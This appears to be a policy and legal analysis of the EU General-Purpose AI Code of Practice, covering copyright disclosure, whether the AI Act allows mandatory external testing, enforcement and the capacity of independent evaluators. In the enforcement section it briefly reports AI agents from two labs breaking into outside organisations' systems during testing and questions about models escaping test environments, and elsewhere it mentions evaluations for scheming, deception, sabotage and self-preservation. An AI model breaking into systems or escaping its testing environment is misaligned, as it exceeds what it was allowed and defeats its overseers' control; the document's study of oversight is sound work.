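The Commission mainly answers that the Act requires only a summary. It also says that the template will help copyright holders exercise their rights, in an announcement reproduced in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. Rightsholders reply that most of them cannot learn from such a summary whether they have a claim, which defeats the purpose the Act gives for it. They are right about the purpose, but a summary can help them enforce their rights even if it is not enough on its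 own. For example, an author who knows that a provider crawled a particular site might have grounds to ask a court to order more disclosure.

On 10 March 2026 the Parliament largely took the rightsholders' side. European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution without binding force, contains three main proposals on disclosure:

1. Providers would supply "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training".
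2. A trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, could notify rightsholders that a provider had used their content.
3. If a provider failed to meet these duties, courts would presume that it had used the work in question, unless it could prove otherwise. A provider that lost would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

The resolution addresses more than training. Press publishers also lose readers when a chatbot retrieves and summarises an article, and the template covers this use only if the provider trains on the article too. The Parliament therefore wants crawlers to identify themselves to websites, and AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. GESAC, which represents 32 authors' societies, had already welcomed the legal affairs committee's vote for the report behind the resolution.

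The resolution gives rightsholders political support but weakens their legal argument. The Parliament called on the Commission to propose new rules, which suggests that the existing ones do not require an itemised list. It also noted shortcomings in the code's copyright chapter but welcomed its "direction of travel", a much milder judgement than calling the whole package a betrayal. The Parliament noted that copyright arises automatically, without registration. That protects creators, but it also means that providers have no complete register showing which of several billion pages are protected and who owns them. The March 2025 statement included no figures to support its claim that disclosure needs "little technical or financial effort".

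### Where defenders and critics disagree

People who agree that outside testing is necessary disagree about the exemptions from it. Soder and Oueslati wanted to exempt only developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one, partly because new evaluation firms need to be certain of demand before they enter the market. The chairs also exempted similarly safe models, on the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. If evaluators are scarce, it makes sense for them to test the most capable new model instead of its cheaper versions, but each exemption also reduces demand for new evaluation firms.

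The legislators' longer list of risks would make this conflict worse. Outside testing applies separately to each systemic risk, so a provider that had to assess discrimination and privacy for every model would need qualified outside testers for those too. Some providers would fail to find them and could then use the exemption that even Soder and Oueslati accept. The chairs instead wanted enforcement limited to risks specific to frontier AI. That would make thorough testing of those risks easier, but would leave the legislators' main concern largely to other laws.

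The code's defenders and the rightsholders want different information about training data disclosed to different people. The code lets evaluators see the data relevant to a safety test, in confidence. If a biology team noticed pirated textbooks in that data, it probably could not tell the publishers. Rightsholders don't need access to the data itself, but they want to know which works are in it, and according to the resolution's recitals this information is not a trade secret. The Partnership on AI's position is between these two, since it wants more guidance on what model documentation providers should publish to support independent evaluation. A trusted intermediary could partly meet both demands by receiving a list of the works in confidence and contacting the rightsholders, if it could identify them.

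The two camps also differ on whether a weak code is better than none. Losing the code would change little about the public summary for rightsholders, because the template also binds providers that don't sign. The chairs had more to lose, because without the code no text would commit a provider to independent testing before release unless the Commission wrote its own rules.

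## Whether a voluntary code may ask for what the law leaves open

A voluntary code may ask for almost anything that companies are willing to sign. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or obstructing an investigation, but not for breaching the code as such. "Overreach" can therefore mean two things. The first is that the code contains a measure that Article 55 does not strictly require, which is hard to deny for outside testing but may not be unlawful. The second is that officials treat that measure as law, even for companies that never signed, which would be unlawful if the Act leaves the choice of testers to the provider.

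### Wording, context and purpose

EU courts interpret a law by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of who should manage risk inside a company, applies the same methods to another part of the code. It also considers the general principles of proportionality, which limits a burden to what is necessary to achieve its aim, and *effet utile*, which favours readings that make a law effective.

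The objectors have the stronger argument on wording. Article 55 does not mention outside testers, and recital 114 joins internal and external testing with "or". The Digital Services Act is far more explicit. Its Article 37 requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. It excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform other services on the same matters, or who have audited it for more than ten years in a row, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. Auditors must also check whether platforms have kept the commitments they made in codes of conduct. Legislators wrote these rules in 2022, so they could have explicitly required outside testing of AI models in 2024, but they did not.

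The AI Act's lack of an audit duty is good evidence that legislators did not want compulsory audits of AI providers, but weaker evidence that they did not want compulsory outside tests. A platform's auditor reviews its compliance with a large part of the law that governs platforms, while outside evaluators under the code only test a model for particular risks. Article 55 also leaves out almost every other detail of evaluation. It does not specify how long tests should last, for example, yet nobody concludes that a test of any length will do.

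Defenders of outside testing rely on the phrase "state of the art", but in Article 55(1)(a) it describes "protocols and tools", and an evaluator is neither. They can reply that a protocol may specify who carries it out. A double-blind drug trial, for example, is defined partly by what the people running it are not allowed to know. "State of the art" is also a higher standard than "common practice". The German version of the Act uses *Stand der Technik*, which in German law refers to advanced methods that have proved workable, whether or not most firms have adopted them. EU courts give EU terms their own meaning, so the German usage isn't decisive, but it weakens the objection that outside testing cannot be state of the art until everybody does it.

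The argument from purpose starts with the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If companies' own tests tend to miss dangers, or if officials have no reason to trust the results, a duty that companies can meet alone may achieve little. However, the principle of effectiveness (*effet utile*) only rules out readings that make a duty pointless. It does not oblige a court to choose the most effective of several workable readings, and testing by a competent internal team is useful. The argument is much stronger for a provider that has no virologists, or no clearance to see secret information about nuclear weapons. Such a provider cannot properly assess the related risks by itself, so the Act arguably already requires it to get outside help.

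Article 56 gives the code more latitude than Article 55 gives the Commission. Codes must cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and their subjects include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risk. The choice of who performs a test is surely a modality. Article 56 also ties codes to the "proper application" of the Act, so "at least" may not allow entirely new duties, but outside testing is a way to perform an existing duty. Most likely, the code can offer outside testing as one way to comply with Article 55, and the Act leaves other ways open.

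### The constitutional objection

The legal scholar Martin Ebers made the case for overreach most carefully in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), an essay on the third draft. Ebers did not argue that outside testing was unreasonable. His objection was about who may impose it:

1. A company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, and the EU's Court of Justice treats such standards as "part of EU law".
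2. The code would have a similar effect once the Commission approved it by an implementing act, so it would also be part of EU law and would have to respect the rule of law.
3. An implementing act may "neither amend nor supplement" the legislation it implements.
4. The draft supplemented the Act, because it required independent outside risk assessments before release, which Article 55(1)(a) and recital 114 do not.
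5. The Commission would therefore exceed its powers if it approved the draft without changes.

The third step is settled law. The fourth step is correct that the Act contains no explicit duty, but it takes only part of the text into account. Ebers did not discuss Article 55(1)(b), on which the Commission now relies, or recital 114, which lists independent external testing as an option. The recital shows that legislators at least considered outside testers. The drafters later narrowed the measure from risk assessments to model evaluations, which brings it closer to what the article covers.

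The second and fifth steps are now out of date. The Commission never adopted the implementing act, and in July 2026 legislators removed its power to do so and stated that codes confer no presumption of conformity. The comparison with harmonised standards is therefore much weaker, and there is no approval for a court to annul. Legislators left outside testing in the code but removed the procedure that would have made such testing constitutionally awkward.

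The part of the argument that still holds is Ebers's expectation that the code would shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act, whatever the code's formal status. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), where it held that guidelines from the European Banking Authority were not binding, so nobody could have them annulled directly. But national courts could still ask the Court to rule on their validity, and the authority could issue guidelines only within the powers that legislators had given it. A court that applied this approach to the Commission's endorsement of the code would have to decide whether Article 56 allows a code to cover outside testing, and for the reasons above, it probably does.

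Ebers also objected to two copyright measures. The final code omits one, on checking whether other people's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, but keeps the substance of the other. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) describes the final chapter as requiring signatories to use technical safeguards against copyright infringement and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Article 53(1)(c) requires only a policy for complying with copyright law, and Ebers argued that neither the Act nor the EU's copyright directive makes a model provider responsible for what other companies' systems produce. That objection is still worth answering, though it gets much less attention than the one about testers.

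Ebers also objected that the code was drafted on a very short timetable, without formal rules and without meaningful involvement by standardisation experts. These criticisms are fair, but they are hard to turn into a legal claim because Article 56 prescribes very little procedure.

### What other codes and laws require

Article 56(1) instructs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. The drafters had two of these from the start: the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process in October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The others came later. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November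 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

| Text | Binding? | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | No | Developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | Companies consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all. They also promise internal and external red teaming. |
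| EU code (2025) | No | Signatories have outsiders evaluate models before release, with exemptions. |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Large developers publish their approach to using third parties, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Yes | Broadly follows SB 53 and relies on disclosure. |
| Paris Call (2026) | No | Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate". |

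The EU code is the most demanding of these texts on outside testing. The two American laws are binding, but a developer could apparently comply by describing a limited role for outsiders. If the drafters had followed international practice, they would have written something close to the second draft, with outside assessment only in certain cases. But the AI Office only has to take other approaches into account, and all of these texts treat outside testing as a normal part of managing serious risks.

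Meta was one of the original 16 companies to make the Seoul commitments, which listed internal and external red teaming among "current best practices" more than a year before Meta objected to the code. A company that made these commitments will struggle to argue that outside testing is not part of the state of the art. However, a political promise is not a legal admission, and external red teaming can be much lighter than what Appendix 3.5 requires.

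The Hiroshima code is more useful to the objectors. The EU took part in the G7 process that produced it, and the text appeared about six weeks before negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. Recital 114 of the Act has almost the same phrase, but with "internal *or* independent external testing" where the G7 text has "and". If negotiators changed the word deliberately, the change is better evidence of a free choice than anything in the companies' papers. But it could be loose drafting at the end of a rushed negotiation, and the wording alone cannot show which.

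### The Commission's reading of Article 55(1)(b)

In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (21 October 2026), the European Commission calls the involvement of external evaluators "a key element for assessing and mitigating the systemic risks", "as set out in Article 55(1)(b)" and specified in the code. The page introduces the report of an online workshop in July, where the AI Office presented proposed requirements for evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

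Relying on point (b) lets the Commission avoid the objectors' best text, the "or" in recital 114. That word concerns model evaluations, the subject of point (a), and nothing comparable accompanies the duty in point (b) to assess and mitigate risks. But the Commission would also lose the support of the words "state of the art", which are in point (a). And because the code has outsiders conduct model evaluations, a court might doubt that a general duty to assess risk can remove a choice that the recital leaves open for evaluations specifically.

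The Commission's sentence is also ambiguous. "As set out in" could refer to the involvement of outside evaluators, which would misdescribe the article, since point (b) does not mention them. Or it could refer only to assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Commission would then be making a more modest claim, that the Act sets the duty and the code specifies outside evaluators as one means of meeting it. This second reading is easier to defend, and it leaves a non-signatory free to propose a different means.

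Only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means, and a web page about a workshop is not a formal interpretation of it. The European Commission describes the workshop report as the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. Companies will still study the report for signs of what officials expect. The page links the scoring system to the Office's task of checking compliance with the Act and does not limit the system to companies that signed the code.

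### How voluntary the code is in practice

Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, distinguished two ways a code can be voluntary. A provider can choose whether to sign, and a signatory can choose to promise more than the law requires. They warned that companies would have little reason to make such promises if officials enforced them like legal duties, and suggested either a "firewall" between legal requirements and extra commitments or protection from penalties for signatories that tried in good faith to keep their commitments. The Commission offered signatories leniency for the first year, but the final code does not mark outside testing as an extra commitment.

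Signing has been more flexible in one respect than the Act suggests. Gil Gasiola noted that the Act seems to let only providers without systemic-risk models sign only part of the code, but xAI signed just the safety chapter.

In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory could show its compliance with a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with the code's. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Gil Gasiola expected the code to become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies stayed out, and a gap analysis would use it as one.

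Suppose a non-signatory has a red team of 60 people who report to the board instead of the product division. The provider also gives a government institute two weeks with each new model to test for biological and cyberattack risks. A gap analysis against the code would show no outside testing for loss of control or manipulation, and two weeks of testing for the other two risks, where the code gives four weeks as an example. The provider would have to explain why its own team is good enough. The Commission should accept a convincing explanation, since the Act allows alternatives, but the provider would still have to defend each departure from a code it never signed.

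Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This wording is a lawyer's paraphrase and may not reflect the Office's position precisely. If it does, the Office's test is stricter than the Act's, which requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the code's chapters.

### Enforcement since August 2026

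According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not enough, the Office can demand information, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce risks, impose fines, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

A company cannot avoid outside testing altogether by staying out of the code, because the European Commission has the power to test models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its officials or independent experts acting for them can receive access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track what the testers do. This access goes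 deeper than much of what companies resisted in the code, and it has an explicit legal basis. The power doesn't replace testing before release, since the Commission chooses when to use it and has no duty to examine every model.

The Commission must consider whether its experts have had contracts with any provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Firms that regularly test models for providers under the code may therefore find it harder to work for the Commission.

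Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described the AI Office's requests of 24 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how much access developers gave external evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, how they protected models from theft, and how they monitored use after release. Some providers of advanced models did not receive these questions because they had already been in close contact with officials. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Those contacted included developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

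In October Virkkunen again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. By then attention had moved to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. The dispute there is about the reach of the Act itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest that it does.

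When officials ask a signatory about external evaluators, they are checking whether it has kept its commitment under the code, but they can ask a non-signatory only to find out how it meets Article 55. They may ask without assuming that the Act requires external evaluators, but a company that has used none will expect further questions.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, which are equal at a turnover of €500 million (15 / 0.03). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies above that size and €15 million for smaller ones, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. A first fine over a disputed duty would probably be far lower than the maximum.

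A company can be fined for refusing an information request even if it has otherwise complied, Stan reported. In practice the Commission would send a further request first, according to Euractiv. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases it can act sooner, and may temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds on initial review that the provider has broken the law.

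The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the same regulation. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A company that released a model without outside testing in autumn 2026 could therefore face questions about it well into the 2030s.

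The Commission must weigh a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine. Kutterer and Karathanasis suggested that breaking those commitments might bring extra penalties, but this seems doubtful because the grounds for a fine that they list do not include a breach of the code. However, the Commission has to show that an infringement was intentional or negligent, and a signatory that ignored a measure it had promised to follow would find it harder to claim it did not know.

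The code is legally voluntary, and a company that stays out mainly faces less certainty and more paperwork. That can still leave a small developer little real choice, so the objectors' complaint that companies are pressured to sign is stronger than their complaint that the code oversteps legal powers.

### What a court would have to decide

The clearest test would come if the Commission fined a non-signatory for releasing a model without outside testing, and the company challenged the decision in the EU's courts. Under Article 101 of the Act, the judges could cancel, reduce or even increase the fine. They would have to decide:

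- whether Article 55 can ever require outside testing, given the "or" in recital 114;
- whether it did so for this model and this risk at the time of release, which depends on how competent testers then worked;
- whether the company's own methods were adequate, and whether the Commission had examined them on their merits.

The Commission's decision would be most open to challenge on the last point. If it faulted the company only for not using the outside testers the code requires, it would be enforcing a voluntary text as law, and EU courts would probably annul the decision. Its case would be much stronger if it could show that the company's tests had missed a dangerous capability that outside specialists routinely look for. The courts usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission, but they do check its facts and reasoning.

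Challenging the code directly in court would be harder. Neither the code nor the Commission's favourable assessment of it in August 2025 seems to bind anyone, so a court would probably refuse to hear the case. The two-month deadline for challenging the assessment also passed long ago.

The enforcement reported up to early December 2026 consisted of information requests, which come well before a fine. A company could challenge a request in court, but the case would mainly be about whether officials needed the information, and the judges might never rule on what Article 55 means.

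## Whether independent testing can be done at scale

Even if the code may lawfully include outside testing, companies argue that there are too few evaluators, and too little time and money, to do it on the scale required. Based on other figures, there are probably enough evaluators to test the leading models of 5 to 15 providers, if each test takes about 20 business days, the example given in the code. There are too few to test a hundred models a year, or to carry out the much longer assessments that some developers began to allow in late 2026.

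### How many evaluators there are

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that specialist organisations testing the safety of the most advanced models probably had "only a few hundred full-time employees" between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far less. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for evaluators, so they should know the field's size but also have an interest in seeing it grow.

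The number of organisations able to test AI models independently depends on how strictly one counts. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended a workshop for evaluators in December 2024. Participants in that workshop and another in April 2025 could join the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, but attendance shows interest more than ability. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications. Even that figure may be too high, because the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, let applicants rely on influential writing about AI governance instead of testing experience. At the low end, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which works on shared standards, in December 2025. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

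These organisations are not interchangeable. SecureBio, for example, tests for biological risks and could not easily replace Apollo. Cybersecurity has the most people to draw on, because companies have long hired outsiders to attack their computer systems, but Brundage and colleagues describe testing for security problems specific to AI as much less developed. Government institutes choose their own priorities, so a provider cannot simply book one for the month before a release.

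### How long a test takes, and what it costs

Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. The Future of Life Institute collected figures on the longest continuous access that some developers gave any outside evaluator before release. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. The code's example of four weeks is therefore more than OpenAI gave but less than xAI gave.

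The provider normally decides how long evaluators get, so a three-day test may reflect the release schedule more than a shortage of testers. Evaluators also complain of very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change halfway through. A provider that fixed these problems would get more testing from the same people.

Cost is harder to assess because most contracts are confidential, but the UK institute's budget allows a rough estimate. Dividing its annual £66 million by 100 technical staff and 220 working days gives £3,000 per person per day. This is probably too high, since the institute has more than 100 such staff and its budget pays for much besides testing. At that rate, a team of six would cost £360,000 for 20 days. Testing four risks twice a year would cost one provider about £2.9 million and 15 providers about £43 million, which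 is less than the institute's annual budget.

The provider would also have to pay for computing power and its own engineers' time, which may be the more serious cost. These sums are small for the largest developers, as Soder and Oueslati argued. Cost is a much stronger objection for a small developer whose model only just crosses the threshold.

### A capacity estimate

An estimate of demand and supply needs several assumptions:

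- Between 5 and 15 providers each need two full assessments a year, in line with the code's six-monthly reassessment of the most capable models.
- Each assessment covers the four risks that the code specifies, with one team spending 20 business days on each.
- Twenty organisations, the number selected for the AI Office's workshop, each have one team available for 220 days a year.

Demand for testing would be 5 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 800 team-days a year with 5 providers and 2,400 with 15. Evaluators could supply 20 × 220 = 4,400 team-days a year, so they could meet the demand in either case.

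One team per organisation is a guess, but it fits the estimate of total staff. If "a few hundred" means 300 people, and two in five are testing models at any time, there are 120 testers, enough for 20 teams of six. The UK institute could probably staff several teams, while some of the smaller organisations could probably staff none.

| Situation | Full assessments a year | Team-days needed | Share of supply |
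|---|---|---|---|
| 5 providers, two assessments each | 10 | 800 | 18% |
| 15 providers, two assessments each | 30 | 2,400 | 55% |
| 33 models, one assessment each | 33 | 2,640 | 60% |
| 15 providers, six assessments each | 90 | 7,200 | 164% |
| 100 models, one assessment each | 100 | 8,000 | 182% |
| 100 models, 70 of them exempt | 30 | 2,400 | 55% |

A full assessment takes 80 team-days, so 20 teams can do 55 a year. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how many models need one. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025), an AI Office policy officer writing in a personal capacity, counted about 33 models above the computation threshold in July 2025. The number has presumably risen since, and the code's chairs expected hundreds within a few years.

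The exemption for similarly safe models can greatly reduce the demand for testing. If ten developers have ten models each, and only each developer's leading model needs full assessments, twice a year, demand is 1,600 team-days instead of the 8,000 needed to assess all 100 models once. But if 50 developers have two models each, few can use the exemption for their first model, and assessing those first models once takes 4,000 team-days, nearly the whole supply. A partial exemption also helps, since a model that is similarly safe for three of the four risks needs 20 team-days instead of 80.

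Exempt models could still receive some outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders make more use of automated checks that detect changes in a model. These checks would take far less time than a full evaluation and could catch some models that are less similar than the provider believes.

The frequency of releases matters nearly as much as the number of models. If 15 providers each released six substantially stronger versions a year, and each version needed all four tests, the testing would take 7,200 team-days. The actual figure would be lower because some earlier results would remain valid, but frequent releases could still exceed the evaluators' capacity even if the code covered no more companies than the chairs intended.

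### Where shortages would appear first

Evaluators may have enough time in total but too little of one kind of expertise. With 15 providers, testing for each risk takes 600 team-days a year, or almost three teams working full time. If only two of the 20 organisations could test for harmful manipulation, they would offer 440 team-days, and about a quarter of the demand would go unmet while other evaluators had time to spare. For that risk, some providers would then have to use the exemption for those that search for an evaluator but fail to find one.

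Releases can also come at the same time. Twenty teams can test five models at once for all four risks. If 15 providers finished their models in the same week, the last five would wait 40 business days, or eight weeks, for testing to begin. Google warned of this "bottleneck", which could occur even with plenty of capacity over the whole year. Booking evaluators in advance would reduce the risk, but an evaluator that has promised a fixed week to one company may be unable to help when another finishes training early.

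Evaluators also can't spend all 220 days testing, because they need time to invent new tests as models improve and old tests become too easy. If this took half their time, supply would fall to 2,200 team-days, slightly below what 15 providers need. But one team may be able to use the same test on several models, which the estimate doesn't account for.

Brundage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without such a calculation. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months, mostly through an API, with access to several versions of the model and its chains of thought. They think outsiders could probably provide this level broadly. The second takes months and draws on internal documents and interviews with staff across the company. The third involves several years of continuous oversight, and the fourth is meant to detect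 deliberate deception by the company. If every leading developer wanted audits at the highest levels, evaluators could not meet the demand immediately.

The code's 20-day tests are closest to the lowest level of audit, although the code can require deeper access to a model's internals. The tests are also narrower, since even an audit at that level includes some examination of how the company is run.

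### How the AI Office proposes to judge evaluators

The supply of evaluators also depends on who counts as qualified and independent. At the workshop on 15 July 2026, 19 of the 20 selected organisations discussed the AI Office's planned scoring system for evaluators. According to the European Commission, the system's criteria are much like the code's, and the Office intends to disclose at least parts of the system.

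The participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system, including how to score financial and management independence. The Office responded during the meeting and in the report it published on 21 October.

It is difficult for evaluators to be financially independent of AI developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from developers. They warn that financial auditors have failed badly when a few large clients provided most of their income, as at Enron. But a strict limit on the share of income from any one developer would be hard to meet in such a small market. If the AI Office set the limit at 20%, an evaluator with no other income would need at least five developers as clients, which would be every provider if there were only five.

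A stricter standard could therefore create the shortage that companies complain about. If the scores ruled out half of the 20 organisations, supply would fall to 2,200 team-days. Such a shortage may be a reason to find other sources of money, but not to accept evaluators who depend on the companies they test, since their results would be worth less. Brundage and colleagues mention levies on the industry, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

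Public scores would also make it easier to check a provider's claim that it could find no suitable evaluator. If several evaluators had high scores for the risk in question, the provider would need to explain why it had not used them. The claim would be much stronger if no evaluator had a high score.

The Office has also tried judging evaluators by their work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that members of the network had reviewed outside assessments at a workshop that spring to help the Commission prepare rules on how to evaluate models. Such reviews take up evaluators' time, but they may reveal more about evaluators' competence than their doctorates do.

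The requirements discussed in July apply to evaluators that providers engage under the code. The June call explicitly excluded experts the Commission may appoint to test a model, so an evaluator who qualifies for one role would not automatically qualify for the other.

### Which providers have used outside testers

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025, using their published reports and their answers to a survey.

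| Developer and model | Outside testers | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI and the UK institute | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception, safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The UK institute and Apollo Research | Misalignment, such as deception and self-preservation |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations, paid by Google DeepMind | Autonomous systems, cyberattacks, weapons risks, risks to society |
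| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed organisations | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body | General safety, including scheming and cyberattacks |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only some of this testing shows what companies did after signing the code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the Commission named the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The version of Gemini that outsiders tested dates from May, and Grok-4 came out in July. The tests of these two earlier models suggest that Google and xAI could find evaluators before any code required them to.

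OpenAI has continued to use outside testers. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed an assessment of GPT-5.6, including pre-release versions, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

Google and Anthropic also took part in a joint exercise with OpenAI and Meta. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, or 21 working days, so one organisation covered four of the largest developers in about the time that the code suggests for a single test. But METR looked at only one kind of risk, misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, and did not publish the report until May. The exercise also differed from the pre-release evaluation that the code requires.

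Meta took part without having signed the code. Its objection to a legal duty evidently does not extend to all outside scrutiny.

Less information is public about other signatories' outside testing. Brundage and colleagues name Amazon among the companies that have published details about particular outside evaluations, but describe xAI's and Mistral's involvement as variable. Google had also said less than OpenAI or Anthropic about whom it worked with. When a provider names its testers, outsiders can check whether those testers are qualified and how many other companies rely on them.

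None of the tests listed for GPT-5 clearly covers harmful manipulation, one of the code's four risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, but not attempts to change what people believe. Microsoft's red team did examine psychosocial harms, but Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and would have difficulty passing as independent. This gap is consistent with the worry that evaluators for manipulation are scarce, but OpenAI may also have had a test done without publishing it, or considered the model similarly safe for that risk.

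No signatory appears to have said publicly that it skipped outside testing because it could not find an evaluator. This is only weak evidence that evaluators are plentiful, because the Model Reports that would show such a case are confidential. The largest developers are also the most attractive clients, because their models are the most interesting to study. A smaller company would probably be the first to have trouble finding an evaluator, and the public might never learn of it, though the AI Office could find out by requesting information.

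### Longer assessments and the growth of supply

Some evaluators now argue that a few weeks with a nearly finished model are not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, because serious problems can arise long before release. This approach, called embedded evaluation, would need many more working days than the code's example.

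In September 2026, leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but reached the same conclusion about access.

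Even these limited pilots use a lot of staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 87 working days each, or some 520 person-days in total, compared with 120 for a team of six on a 20-day test. Six people would have been at least 30% of Apollo's staff at the start of the year, so unless it has grown, it will have far fewer people left to work for anyone else.

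Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. This protects Transluce's financial independence, but someone else has to pay its staff, so the arrangement would be hard to repeat for 15 companies without a great deal of philanthropic funding. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

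If testing for each of the code's four risks took 87 team-days, two assessments a year for 15 providers would take 10,440 team-days, more than twice the supply. Embedding teams in companies could reduce this, because a team can follow several models as they develop without relearning the company's systems each time. One permanent team at each of the 15 providers would require only 3,300 team-days a year. But each team would need experts in biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and few evaluators have them all.

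The code does not currently require embedded evaluation, but the AI Office is interested in it, and both the Act and the code refer to the state of the art. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for a workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its questions cover how long evaluators should stay, which risks embedding suits best, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. They also cover whether there should be public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators, and who should grade them. If the Office came to expect embedding for every risk, the companies' complaint about scarce evaluators would become much stronger.

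The supply of evaluators can also grow. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators, training academics, and pairing large professional firms with small specialist ones. They also recommend carefully limited legal protection for evaluators who test in good faith. Without it, a small evaluator might refuse to examine the riskiest models, since one lawsuit could cost far more than its fee.

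Soder and Oueslati wanted guaranteed demand to attract new firms, but Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than evaluators can do well encourages them to cut corners. They want public reports on the field's capacity and quality at least every quarter, so that legislators and insurers can set realistic demands. Academics are probably the quickest source of new evaluators, because many already have the technical skills, but some will hope to work for an AI developer later, which creates a conflict of interest.

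## Whether outside testing finds what companies miss

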